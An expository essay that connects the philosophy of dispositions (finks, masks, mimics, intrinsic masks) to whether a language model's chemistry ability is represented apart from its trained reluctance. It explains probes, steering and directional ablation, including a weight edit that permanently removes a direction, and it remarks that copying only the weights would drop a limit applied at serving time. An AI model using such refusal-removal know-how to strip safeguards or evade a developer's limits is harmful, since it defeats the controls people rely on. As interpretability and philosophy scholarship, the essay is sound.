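# Can a representation encode what a model can do apart from what it will do?

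## Dispositions, activations and steering

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. People who test such models want to know both a model's capability, which is what it can reliably do, whether or not it does it, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do given the incentives and cues of its situation. A model can have the capability to do something without the propensity to do it.

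Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, tested models from several companies on 800 questions about single molecules, typically their weight or number of rings. There were eight kinds of question, with a hundred of each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined between 38 and 75 questions, depending on how much reasoning its settings allowed. It therefore responded to at least some questions of every kind, so ignorance of chemistry is a poor explanation for the ones it declined.

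Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests about biology and divert many of them to a less capable model. Anthropic's help page lists chemistry among the subjects handled the same way, so the obstacle in the molecule test may have been outside the model. The more interesting case is a model whose own training makes it decline chemistry questions it could answer, even when no filter intervenes.

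If a model is reluctant to answer a question, does anything inside it represent its ability to answer separately from its reluctance? If so, would suppressing that representation remove the ability? Both questions concern a property that is not being displayed. Philosophers have studied such properties for decades, usually using the example of a drinking glass that is fragile but has not broken.

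### The fragile glass

A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nothing ever hits it. Fragility is a disposition, a property that a thing has in virtue of what it would or could do under certain conditions. The condition that triggers a disposition is its stimulus (here, a blow), and the resulting behaviour is its manifestation (here, breaking). *Dispositions and Powers* (Friend and Kimpton-Nye, 2023) treats it as a platitude that a thing disposed to behave in some way may never do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) makes the stronger claim that nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. If that is right, we cannot determine what a model is disposed to say solely from what it has said so far.

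The obvious way to pin the idea down is the simple conditional analysis, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed in the middle of the twentieth century:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C.

M stands for the manifestation and C for the stimulus. The word "would" makes the analysis a counterfactual conditional, a claim about what would happen in a case that may never arise. The analysis needs this because the plain "if" of elementary logic makes "if C then M" true whenever C is false, so every object that never meets the stimulus would count as having the disposition. In Friend and Kimpton-Nye's example, an iron pot that never undergoes any stress would come out just as fragile as a porcelain vase. Likewise, a model that nobody had ever asked about chemistry would count as disposed both to answer every chemistry question and to refuse every one.

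The conditional analysis is still the usual place to start, but it has well-known counterexamples even with the right conditional. These include finks, which give or remove a disposition just when its stimulus occurs, and masks, which stop a disposition from showing without removing it.

It also needs a stimulus and a manifestation, which everyday words often don't specify. For example, it is unclear whether "fragile" applies to something that breaks when twisted, or to a house of cards, which collapses but leaves every card whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *conventional* dispositions such as fragility, whose names don't state the stimulus and manifestation, from *canonical* ones such as the disposition to break in response to a blow, whose names do. David Lewis recommended translating the conventional word into canonical terms before analysing the disposition.

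"Can do chemistry" is a conventional phrase that has to be translated into a stimulus and a manifestation. If the stimulus is a plain request and the manifestation is a correct answer, then on the simple analysis the reluctant model lacks the disposition, because it would decline if asked. But the same model, at the same moment, may well be disposed to answer correctly when a request is worded so that it doesn't trigger the refusal. Whether the model is disposed to answer therefore depends on the conditions specified.

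The *causal basis* of a disposition is the set of properties of a thing that, together with the stimulus, cause the manifestation. A glass breaks when struck, for example, presumably because of how its molecules hold together. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson, who gave the standard definition in 1982, also allowed for dispositions that work only by chance, where the basis and the stimulus together fix the probability of the manifestation. That version suits language models, which usually choose each word at random from a weighted set of options, so the same question may get an answer one time and a refusal another.

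Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argued that in a deterministic world every disposition must have a basis. If a glass would break when struck, then something sufficient for the breaking is already in place, and that is the basis. Philosophers who resist the general claim tend to cite the charge and spin of fundamental particles, which may have no underlying structure. A language model's skill at chemistry is not a fundamental physical property, so we can safely assume that it has a basis.

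Philosophers disagree about how a disposition relates to its basis. David Armstrong held that they are the same property. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson held that a disposition is the further property of having some basis that produces the relevant behaviour. Friend and Kimpton-Nye sympathise with this second view, since opioids are not the only things that make people sleepy. It also seems to fit models better. Two models might work out the weight of a molecule by quite different internal routes, and it would be odd to deny that they share an ability. A single model could also have two routes, in which case it would keep the ability if one were blocked.

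### Weights and activations

The basis has to be somewhere in the model, and a model holds two very different kinds of number.

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. A large model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while people use it. They are arranged in a stack of *layers*. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses models with 32 and 48 layers. The program splits incoming text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. An *activation* is the vector at a given layer and position, which is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. A hundred-token question produces 3,200 activations in a 32-layer model, and the model computes its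 next token from the activations at the last layer.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network as a learned algorithm. The weights implement steps that transform the activations into an output.

A model's weights persist from one input to the next, while its activations belong to a single run. If someone asks a model about benzene and then starts a new conversation about Portuguese verbs, the weights are the same in both, but the activations from the benzene question play no part in the second. Within one conversation, later words can draw on activations computed for earlier ones. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar distinction in the philosophy of mind. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, which is a *dispositional* belief,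 while a judgement that someone is actively making is *occurrent*. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional states and the activations occurrent ones.

The same reasoning applies to abilities. The model still has the ability to do chemistry when nobody is using it, just as the glass is still fragile on its shelf. It has weights then but no activations, so the basis of any standing ability must lie in the weights and the fixed program that runs them. An activation is like the stress in the glass when it is struck, a stage between stimulus and manifestation. It may contain a sign of the ability, perhaps a very reliable one, but it cannot be the ability's whole basis.

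### Directions and probes

Researchers nevertheless look mostly at activations, because that is where they can see a model's response to a particular question. We can treat an activation h as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in h. A *direction* is a line in that space along which some property, such as politeness, is thought to increase. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, that this is an assumption about how models store concepts. Many methods make this assumption, though some researchers work with curved shapes instead.

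One way to find a direction is to train a *linear probe*. The researcher collects activations from many texts, labels each text as having the property or lacking it, and fits a vector w and a number b so that the score

w·h + b

comes out positive for one group and negative for the other. The dot product w·h multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. With w = (1, 0) and b = −2, the activation h = (3, 4) scores 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, a "yes". (Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to do the arithmetic by hand.) The probe belongs to the researcher and changes nothing in the model.

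A cheaper method, which *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sets beside the probe, is the *difference-of-means* vector:

v = (mean of h with the property) − (mean of h without it).

Suppose a toy model declined two questions, with activations (3, 4) and (5, 2), and answered two others, with activations (1, 4) and (1, 2). The means are (4, 3) and (1, 3), so their difference is v = (3, 0). Dividing v by its length gives the unit vector u = (1, 0). In this model, the first number is associated with declining and the second is unrelated to it.

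The two methods need not agree. A probe has to tell the groups apart, so it does well to discount any dimension in which each group is widely scattered; the difference of means ignores scatter. Sadeghi and Becker connect the two with a single family of directions,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v,

where Σ is the covariance within the groups, a table of how widely they scatter, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose that v = (1, 1), and that the variance within each group is 4 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, with no correlation between them. At λ = 0 the formula gives a vector proportional to (1, 4), which leans on the less scattered dimension. At λ = 2 it gives (1, 2), and as λ grows it approaches (1, 1), the difference of means. "The direction for refusal" can thus name different lines, depending on who went looking and how.

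Even a successful probe may not have found the property it was meant to detect. Probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, a limitation that Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems. For example, a probe that separates the chemistry questions a model can answer from those it can't might only be detecting the size of the molecule, since large molecules are harder. Similarly, a probe for reluctance might be detecting the topic.

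Chalmers distinguishes two principles that philosophers use to decide what an internal state represents. On the *information* principle, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. On the *use* principle, what a state represents depends on how it affects later processing and behaviour. Probes provide evidence of information, but getting evidence of use requires changing the activation and observing the effects.

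### Steering and ablation

*Steering* means adding a vector to activations, or removing one from them, while the model runs, with its weights unchanged. The additive form is

h' = h + αv,

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. In the toy model, v = (3, 0) points towards declining, so a researcher who wanted answers might set α = −1. The activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and (5, 2) becomes (2, 2). Every input gets the same shift, however much or little of the property it had to begin with.

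*Ablation* removes whatever an activation has along a direction. For a unit vector u,

h' = h − (h·u)u.

If h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the dot product h·u is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so the part of h along u is 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 4). In the same way, the activation (5, 2) becomes (0, 2). After this ablation, the first number is 0 for every input and the second is unchanged. Zero is not necessarily a neutral value, because the toy model's activations had a 1 in that place for the questions it answered.

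*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the operation as running at every token position and in every layer. The operation covers every layer because each one adds its own output to the running total, so a component deleted at layer 10 can come back at layer 11.

If ablation removes a direction u that points along a probe's w, then w·h' is 0 for every input and the probe's score is always b. The earlier probe, with b = −2, outputs "no" every time. This follows from the arithmetic alone, so it isn't evidence that the model has lost anything. If the second number tended to rise and fall with the first, a new probe trained on the second could recover part of the information the old one used.

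Once the steering code stops, the next run proceeds as if nothing had happened. An edit to the weights lasts. Wehner and colleagues give a version of ablation that works this way: for a weight matrix W whose output goes into the running total, replace W with W − uuᵀW. Whatever input the new matrix receives, its output has no component along u. If someone makes this change to every matrix that writes to the running total, the activations can end up much as they would under ablation at run time, but the change now travels with every copy of the model. (Papers also speak of "task vectors", which *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) separates from activation directions. A task vector is the difference between two models' weights, and it lives in a different space.)

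Developers have a practical interest in the difference between what a model can do and what it will do. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted an announcement from Anthropic in June 2026 that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on a small share of requests without telling the user. Anthropic listed steering vectors among its methods. A vector that the serving software adds to the activations is not part of the weights, so anyone who copied only the weights would have the model without that limit.

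## Why a disposition can be present and not show

Something outside an object can change how the object would behave, much as a steering vector can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Philosophers have long discussed such cases, and use them as counterexamples to the simple conditional analysis, according to which an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. The cases can be distinguished by what happens to the disposition's causal basis and to the process that leads from the stimulus to the response.

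### Finks

C. B. Martin published the best-known example in 1994, though Lewis recalls in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that it was folklore among philosophers long before then. A wire is "live" if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to an *electro-fink*, a machine that detects when a conductor touches the wire and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. Current would flow if a conductor touched this wire, so the simple analysis counts the wire as live even when nothing is touching it and it is dead.

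The machine can also run on a *reverse cycle*, where the wire is live but the machine makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it. Current would not flow on contact, so the simple analysis counts the live wire as dead.

In both versions, the machine changes the disposition's causal basis. It gives the dead wire a basis in time for current to flow in the usual way, and it removes the live wire's basis, which stops the process.

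The live wire example raises a worry about timing. If the wire stays live for even an instant after contact, current should flow for that instant, and the wire will have shown its disposition. If it goes dead at the moment of contact, the example needs a cause that acts in no time, and few people have reliable intuitions about such causes. Lewis replied that many manifestations take a while to complete. If the wire is disposed to deliver enough current, for long enough, to electrocute someone, a fast circuit breaker can cut the current off partway through, so an ordinary device can act as a reverse-cycle fink.

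*How To Speak of The Colors* (Johnston, 1992) describes a similar case in the human eye. Rhodopsin, the light-sensitive chemical in the rods of the retina, is crimson in the near dark, but light bleaches it yellow and then transparent, so the light needed to see this colour well tends to destroy it.

Lewis designed another example to block the reply that a finked object lacks the disposition because its readiness to change is part of its character, which a defender of the simple analysis could still give. A sorcerer watches over a glass, resolved to cast a toughening spell the instant anything strikes it. Until then he does nothing to it. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, which are fragile. If a thing's dispositions depend only on its intrinsic properties (what it is like in itself) and the laws of nature, then the sorcerer's glass is fragile too, even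 though it wouldn't break if struck. Much of the later debate is about whether dispositions do depend only on these.

### Masks

Johnston's example is a fragile glass cup with packing inside it. When a glass cup breaks, a few bonds give way, the cup deforms, and then many bonds give way at once. The packing prevents the deformation, so a blow can break the first few bonds but not the cup. The cup is still fragile because it keeps the structure that makes it so, but the packing masks its fragility.

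Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, discusses a medical version in which a person takes the right antidote and survives a fatal dose of poison. The antidote changes the person's body without changing the poison. On Bird's account, a manifestation normally requires both the causal basis and certain surrounding conditions. A fink removes the basis, while an antidote (Bird's word for a mask) interferes with the conditions. A mask can therefore be in place long before the stimulus arrives, whereas a fink that removes a disposition has to act between the stimulus and the manifestation.

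It can be hard to tell which of the two is at work. Bird imagines an irascible man who believes that anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid whenever something annoys him, he loses his irascibility for a time, and the drug is a fink. If he bites his tongue, he stays irascible and merely blocks the display. An onlooker might see the same calm man in both cases. (Johnston's definition requires a mask to be something outside the object, so it is a further question whether a man's own self-control can be one.)

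A mask need not be perfect. Turyn's *On dispositional masks* gives the examples of a lid that keeps most of the heat in a cup of tea and bubble wrap that lowers a glass's chance of breaking from 10% to 1%. Turyn holds that even if the wrapped glass breaks, the wrap still masked its fragility, since otherwise nobody could know whether the wrap was a mask until the glass had hit the floor. Turyn roughly proposes that something masks a disposition if it makes the manifestation less likely than it would be otherwise. On that view, a single drop can't settle whether a mask is present, because the test is how often the glass would break over many drops with the wrap and many without it.

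### Mimics

In an example that Lewis credits, more or less, to Daniel Nolan, a Styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater of Styrofoam hears this sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. While the Hater is within earshot, the dish would break if struck. On the simple analysis, it is therefore disposed to break when struck, yet Styrofoam dishes aren't fragile.

The Hater is a mimic. Unlike the electro-fink, he never gives the dish a basis for fragility. He hears the noise the dish makes when struck and then breaks the dish with his hands, so the dish contributes only the noise to its own breaking.

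Lewis was unsure whether calling the dish fragile would be false or merely misleading. He thought this was a question about the word "fragile", which seems to apply only when something would break through a direct and standard process. Other words, such as "lethal", are less restrictive. In Lewis's slightly simplified account, HIV doesn't itself disrupt any process that keeps a person alive. It disables the body's defences and other infections kill the person, but people still call it a lethal virus.

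### Lewis's reformed analysis

Since finks work on the causal basis, Lewis wrote the basis into the analysis. Slightly simplified, his version is:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and x kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause x to M.

The live wire on the reverse cycle would lose B if a conductor touched it. But if it kept B during the contact, current would flow, so under the analysis it correctly counts as live. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile for the same reason. The dead wire with the electro-fink does not count as live, because it would gain the property it needs only on contact.

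Lewis had to add a clause to keep the dead wire from counting as live. Suppose that conducting requires two properties, B and B′, and that the dead wire has B and would gain B′ on contact. B would then be one cause of the current, so without the clause the wire would count as live. Lewis therefore required C and B together to be the *complete* cause, as far as the object's intrinsic properties go.

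Lewis also requires a disposition to depend on an intrinsic property of the thing that has it. In his example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he has a very large brother who is neither. Anyone who picks a fight with Willie will get hurt, but the disposition responsible belongs to the brother.

We can't define a fragile glass as one that would break if struck while its entire intrinsic character stayed the same. Such a glass wouldn't deform or vibrate, so it wouldn't break. Lewis observed that this would astonish a knowledgeable onlooker.

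The reformed analysis wrongly implies that an object lacks a disposition when that disposition is masked. Johnston's packed cup would keep B throughout and still not break, so the analysis implies that it is not disposed to break when struck. Mimics lead the analysis to attribute a disposition that the object lacks. The Styrofoam dish keeps the microstructure that produces its sound, and that structure helps cause the breaking, so the analysis implies that the dish is disposed to break.

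Lewis responded to both cases by specifying the disposition more carefully. With the dish, he could require the direct and standard process. With poison, he suggested that the stimulus is really "if ingested without its antidote", and he wondered whether this differed from talking of masks in anything more than book-keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a tension here. Suppose the packed cup is disposed to break when struck without packing, but isn't disposed to break when struck. An unpacked duplicate is disposed to break when struck, so two intrinsic duplicates would differ in their dispositions, which Lewis had ruled out when he defended the example of the sorcerer's glass.

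Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* raises a difficulty that doesn't involve interference. Suppose an ordinary glass has a 90% chance of breaking when struck. It is fragile, but it might survive a blow, in which case nothing would have caused it to break. Hájek concludes that it is false that B and the blow *would* cause it to break. The simple analysis also fails for this glass. Anyone who thinks that "would" tolerates a small chance of failure can resist this argument, but whether the glass is fragile shouldn't depend on how that dispute is settled.

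### Denying that the packed glass is disposed to break

Choi argued that Lewis's defence makes his reform unnecessary. If a careful choice of stimulus and manifestation can rescue the reformed analysis from masks and mimics, it can also rescue the simple analysis from finks. Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck *in the absence of packing*. The simple analysis gives both results, since the glass would survive a blow as things are and would break if someone removed the packing before striking it.

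The same treatment covers the other examples. A Styrofoam dish near the Hater really is disposed to break when struck, but it isn't disposed to break when struck in the Hater's absence. This uniformity is attractive because Lewis needs a different device for each kind of case.

Hájek agrees that finks refute the simple analysis as an account of "fragile" and "live", but not as an account of the philosophers' formula "disposed to M when C". On his view, the sorcerer's glass is fragile, but it isn't disposed to break when struck, because the sorcerer would prevent it from breaking. This defence gives up a lot, since most people wanted to understand fragility and took up the formula only as a means to that.

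The main obstacle for Choi and Gundersen is that they must say two duplicate glasses have different dispositions once one of them is put in a padded box. *Dispositions and Powers*, by Friend and Kimpton-Nye, develops this objection by considering a vase that nobody has wrapped. If it too is disposed to break only when struck without wrapping, then no vase is ever disposed simply to break when struck. If its dispositions differ from those of its wrapped twin, then almost any change in a vase's surroundings changes its dispositions. No two vases have quite the same surroundings, so no two would share the dispositions that a mask can block.

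Choi's *Improving bird's antidotes* (2003) grants that Bird's examples succeed if we assume that dispositions are intrinsic. Hájek rejects that assumption. He says that a match in a kitchen is disposed to light but a duplicate in a vacuum is not. Someone who thinks the match in the vacuum is still flammable will reject this claim, so the appeal to duplicates is unlikely to settle the argument by itself.

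Bird objects to building the absence of every antidote into the stimulus, which would define a poison as something disposed to kill those who take it with no antidote to any poison in their bodies. Suppose a patient takes dimercaprol, which counteracts arsenic, and then a cobra bites him. Dimercaprol does nothing against cobra venom, and he dies because the venom is poisonous. The new definition can't explain his death, because he had an antidote to some poison in his body and so the stimulus condition was never met. Nor could we replace the general phrase with a list, because nobody knows all the antidotes. A list of the conditions that keep struck glass from breaking would be just as unmanageable. Friend and Kimpton-Nye mention striking a vase in a vat of honey, or very slowly.

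### Other things being equal

The claim that a fragile thing would break if struck, *other things being equal* (or *ceteris paribus*, as philosophers often write), is informative only if we can specify what the qualification excludes. It has to exclude packing, sorcerers, vats of honey and whatever else might save the glass, and these seem to have nothing in common except that the glass doesn't break. But if that is all they share, the claim means only that the thing would break if struck unless it didn't, which is as true of an anvil as of a glass.

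Martin raised the related objection that if "other things" include the glass's dispositions, the analysis is circular, because it uses dispositions to analyze a disposition.

Specifying "ideal conditions" works no better. Turyn reports an objection from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that a sheet of paper would break when dropped under the ideal conditions for it to do so, so paper would count as fragile. Specifying "normal conditions" at least rules out some cases, but it can still attribute dispositions that an object lacks. A mug of hot coffee will normally cool down when someone says "Abracadabra" over it, but few would say that it is disposed to cool in response to the word.

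The problem may be solvable. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several attempts to give the phrase real content, and philosophers who think the risk of emptiness does no harm. Choi's version relies on what counts as ordinary for people who have the concept in question. Friend and Kimpton-Nye object that this depends too much on those people's minds.

### A proportion of cases

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, gave up the search for the one right conditional. Being specific about the stimulus doesn't help, they argued, because a mask or a mimic can turn up even in perfectly typical conditions. They imagined a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel: if it lands on one particular corner, at exactly the right angle and with exactly the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. That drop could be the very one that a precise definition of fragility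 singles out, and the block would still not be fragile. A delicate crystal glass might have the reverse peculiarity and survive just that drop. Their proposal is:

a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if, in a suitable proportion of C-cases, it would M.

A C-case is a specific way the stimulus can occur, with details filled in, such as the height of a drop and the hardness of the floor. The context determines which proportion of C-cases is suitable.

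Suppose there are only a hundred equally weighted ways to strike an object, and the object has packing around it in twenty of them. A wine glass would break in 72 of the eighty unpacked cases and none of the packed ones, or 72% of all cases. A tumbler would break in 56% of all cases, and a concrete block in 1%. If the context requires an object to break in at least half the cases, the wine glass and the tumbler are disposed to break when struck, and the block is not. The wine glass is also *more* disposed to break than the tumbler, which a single conditional can't express because it is either true or false.

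Packing the wine glass in a box leaves its score at 72%, because the hundred cases already included ones in which it is packed. The packing only determines which kind of case the glass would be in if something struck it today. Finks and mimics fail as counterexamples for the same reason, provided they operate in few of the cases.

The example works because it fixes how many cases there are and how much each one counts. Suppose the packed cases make up 60 of the 100. The wine glass still breaks in 90% of the rest, but that is only 36 cases, which is below the threshold even though the glass hasn't changed.

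There are also infinitely many real cases. Every drop from a height of up to one metre can be paired with a drop from twice that height, so there are exactly as many drops from up to one metre as from up to two. We could measure ranges instead of counting cases, but the proportion would then depend on what we measure. One metre is half of two, but a falling glass's landing speed increases with the square root of the height (ignoring air resistance), so the lower half of the heights covers about 71% of the range of speeds. The proposal therefore needs a principled way to choose between measuring height and measuring speed.

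Some dispositions can't be analyzed by the proportion of cases in which they show. Even light pressure deforms any object slightly, so butter and steel both deform whenever they are pressed. Friend and Kimpton-Nye point out that counting cases can't explain what it means for one thing to be twice as malleable as another.

Chance causes a problem that is easier to fix. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (2011), considers an object with a 99% chance of breaking in every case. If "would break" means "is certain to break", the object would break in none of the cases, and its score is zero. Vetter suggests making each case as detailed as a whole possible world, with the object at its centre. In each world the object either breaks or doesn't, and it breaks in about 99% of them.

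As Turyn notes, the proposal also doesn't explain why a glass it classes as fragile survived a given blow. The cause might be a fink, a mask or luck, and these lead to different predictions. A masked glass will probably break if someone removes the packing and strikes it again, while a glass that a sorcerer has toughened may not. Manley and Wasserman weren't trying to distinguish these causes, but anyone whose only evidence is the surviving glass will need to.

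### A possibility with no stimulus

Vetter was also uneasy about the word "suitable", which conveys very little because the threshold it sets can fall anywhere from just above zero to nearly all cases. A typical fragile glass might break in 70% of the cases in which someone drops it. Manley and Wasserman give the example of Fred, who is disposed to become violent in the evening and does so on about a third of evenings. Some dispositions have no particular stimulus. A talkative person talks when happy or sad, in company or alone, so the cases for talkativeness have to include every situation. If fragility were like this, a fragile glass would break in perhaps fewer than 1% of its cases, since glasses spend most of their time safely in cupboards.

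Vetter's remedy is to drop the stimulus from the definition of every disposition. On this view, a disposition is defined by its manifestation alone, and having it means being *able* to manifest in that way. "Fragile" means something close to "can break". This fits ordinary language, in which words like "soluble" and "breakable" name a result without specifying a trigger.

Vetter treats the possibility of breaking as a matter of degree. An object is disposed to break if it breaks in a large enough share of all the relevant possible situations. That share may be low, but it is higher than it would be for an anvil. Merely being able to break isn't enough, because a hydraulic press can break almost anything. A packed glass easily qualifies, since someone might unpack it and drop it.

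Vetter concedes that some dispositions seem to include a trigger, such as a disposition to sneeze when near flowers. Bird objects that without stimuli we couldn't distinguish dispositions that share a manifestation. Electric charge and mass, for example, both dispose things to exert forces, but under different conditions. Vetter has replied, but her account still inherits the difficulty of measuring proportions of infinitely many situations.

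The accounts can now be set against the same packed glass.

| Account | Is the packed glass disposed to break when struck? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple conditional analysis | No | It would survive a blow |
| Lewis's reformed analysis | No, unless "without packing" is part of the stimulus | It would keep its causal basis and still survive |
| Choi and Gundersen | No, but it is disposed to break when struck without packing | These are two dispositions, and the simple analysis is right about both |
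| "Other things being equal" | Yes, if the phrase excludes packing | The phrase needs a meaning that doesn't make the claim empty |
| Manley and Wasserman | Yes | It would break in enough of the possible cases |
| Vetter | It is disposed to break, with no "when struck" | It can break, and to a high enough degree |

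## Whether a thing can mask its own disposition

Packing can mask a glass cup's fragility, but it is easy to tell from the cup because anyone can remove it. A language model's reluctance is harder to separate from the model. If its developers trained it to decline chemistry questions, they changed the same weights that hold its knowledge of chemistry. Such a model has a masked ability only if a thing can contain the mask for its own disposition, which philosophers call an *intrinsic mask*. An *intrinsic fink* is a built-in property that changes a thing's disposition just when the stimulus occurs. Philosophers dispute whether either is possible.

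The disposition at issue is to answer chemistry questions correctly when someone plainly asks. If the model starts answering such requests after someone retrains it, the two sides disagree about whether the retraining uncovered an ability the model already had or gave it a new one.

Trained refusal can't be a fink for an ability whose basis lies in the weights, because the weights don't change when someone asks the model a question. If the model still has the ability, refusal masks it. The arguments about finks still matter, because philosophers who reject intrinsic finks usually reject intrinsic masks for the same reasons.

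### The enchanted glass

Choi's case against intrinsic finks starts with triangularity, which is usually considered a *categorical* property, one that concerns what a thing is like rather than what it would do. Choi imagined a triangle made of strange stuff that turns into a rectangle as soon as anyone starts counting its corners. The count would come to four, but the object is plainly a triangle until the counting starts.

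A glass could have a matching peculiarity, with the microstructure of an ordinary fragile glass and a built-in property that would remove that microstructure if anything struck it. Choi denies that this glass is fragile. In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield concludes more generally that categorical properties can have intrinsic finks but dispositions can't.

Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reach the same verdict by altering Lewis's story of the sorcerer. In their version, the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, rather than standing guard over it, so that it would lose its fragile structure when struck. They find it plausible that this glass is not fragile, even though its molecules are arranged as before.

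Choi offers two tests that support this. The first is whether the object would respond in the relevant way if the stimulus occurred. The second is whether some possible duplicate, under the same laws of nature, clearly has the disposition. The glass with a sorcerer standing by fails the first test but passes the second, because a duplicate with no sorcerer nearby is clearly fragile. The enchanted glass seems to fail both, because every duplicate is also enchanted.

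Handfield also suggests why a built-in fink would be impossible. On this view, a glass is fragile if its overall intrinsic state would cause it to break if struck without outside interference. Adding an enchantment changes that state, so the glass would no longer be fragile. But a defender of intrinsic masks will say that fragility depends on only some of the glass's properties, so the explanation assumes much of what is in dispute.

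Handfield and Bird illustrate masking by comparing two milk drinkers. Joon is lactose intolerant, but avoids discomfort by mixing the enzyme lactase into his drink. Jim's body makes its own lactase. The enzyme masks Joon's intolerance without removing it. Nobody would say that Jim is also intolerant and that his own lactase masks it.

### Mistakes in arithmetic

Handfield and Bird were responding to a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 might mean addition by "plus", or might mean "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The puzzle is what makes it true that the person means one and not the other. A natural answer is that someone who means addition is disposed to say 125 when asked for 68 plus 57.

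Kripke objected that people make mistakes. Suppose Saul adds 189 and 277, forgets to carry and says 456 instead of 466. If he was disposed to say 456, he seems to have followed a deviant rule correctly. C. B. Martin and John Heil replied that he was disposed to say 466 and that something interfered. This reply works well if a loud noise distracted him. But if the cause was a poor memory, which belongs to Saul and may stay with him for life, Handfield and Bird conclude that he lacks the disposition to give the right answer.

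Michael Fara defends a compromise. Suppose lemons give someone a stomach ache, but drinking a glass of milk first prevents it. Fara holds that the person is still disposed to get the ache, but that an operation that permanently improved their digestion would remove the disposition. Handfield and Bird doubt that milk lining a stomach is intrinsic to the drinker. They reply that even if it is, many of Saul's limitations are permanent.

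We could say instead that Saul has both dispositions, one to answer 466 and one to answer 456. We would then need a reason why the disposition to answer 466 determines which rule he follows. Handfield and Bird call this the *privileging problem*. Pointing to a part of Saul doesn't solve it, because we would still need a reason to privilege that part. For example, a pocket calculator's processor may be able to add numbers of any length while its display holds only ten digits. We would need a reason why the processor alone, rather than the processor and display together, determines what the calculator is disposed to do. Handfield and Bird allow that the problem may have a solution, but say that defenders of the dispositional account haven't given one.

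Daniel Cohen and Handfield made a related argument about moral responsibility in reply to Michael Smith. Smith held that people can keep the ability to act otherwise while something finks or masks it. Cohen and Handfield argued that this can't explain the willing addict, whose addiction is part of the addict.

### A berry that is safe to swallow

Lauren Ashwell's counterexample is a poisonous berry that is safe to swallow whole because its skin is indigestible. Ashwell holds that the berry is still poisonous and that its skin masks the poison, which peeling would expose.

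The berry is also a problem for Manley and Wasserman's proposal to count possible cases. They vary the situation but keep the object as it is, so the berry still has its skin in most of the cases and rarely does harm.

Ashwell also argues that anyone who takes ordinary dispositions to be intrinsic should accept intrinsic masks. A device near the enchanted glass could disable the enchantment, so that a blow would break the glass in the usual way. If the glass is then fragile, its fragility depends on its surroundings. If it isn't, a glass that isn't fragile can break in the usual way when struck. Randolph Clarke similarly objected that Choi's two tests conflict when something outside an object disables its built-in fink.

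Another defender of intrinsic finks imagines a robot with enough charge to kill anyone who touches it. A detachable regulator disconnects the battery on contact, so the robot is safe to touch. Without the regulator, it would electrocute people. It's hard to see how removing the regulator could give the robot a new disposition, since the robot loses a part and gains no battery or wiring.

This argument suggests a test for an intrinsic fink or mask. The object must have a part that we would ordinarily think confers the disposition, and it must be possible to remove the interfering part without adding anything. But removing a part sometimes seems to change what a thing is disposed to do. A boat with its drain plug in isn't disposed to sink, and taking the plug out seems to give it that disposition while adding nothing to the boat.

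Johansen's 2025 account doesn't rely on parts. Take any intrinsic property P of an object, and consider every possible situation, under the actual laws of nature, in which something with P is in the object's place at that time. Johansen calls this set of situations the *contribution* that the object makes by having P. The account, slightly simplified, is:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x has an intrinsic property P such that, in a sufficient proportion of the situations in P's contribution where C holds, the thing with P does M.

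For the berry, P could be the property of having flesh with a certain chemistry. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted situations in which someone swallows a thing with such flesh. In 40 of them the thing also has an indigestible skin and does no harm, and in the other 60 it harms the person. The flesh therefore leads to harm in 60% of the situations, which may well be enough for the berry to count as poisonous. The skin prevents the harm, but the berry still has the flesh and so still has the disposition.

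Johansen also describes John, who tends to ramble when he is nervous and has stopped only through sustained effort. On this account, he is disposed to ramble and also disposed not to. The two dispositions are compatible because different properties of John favour each outcome.

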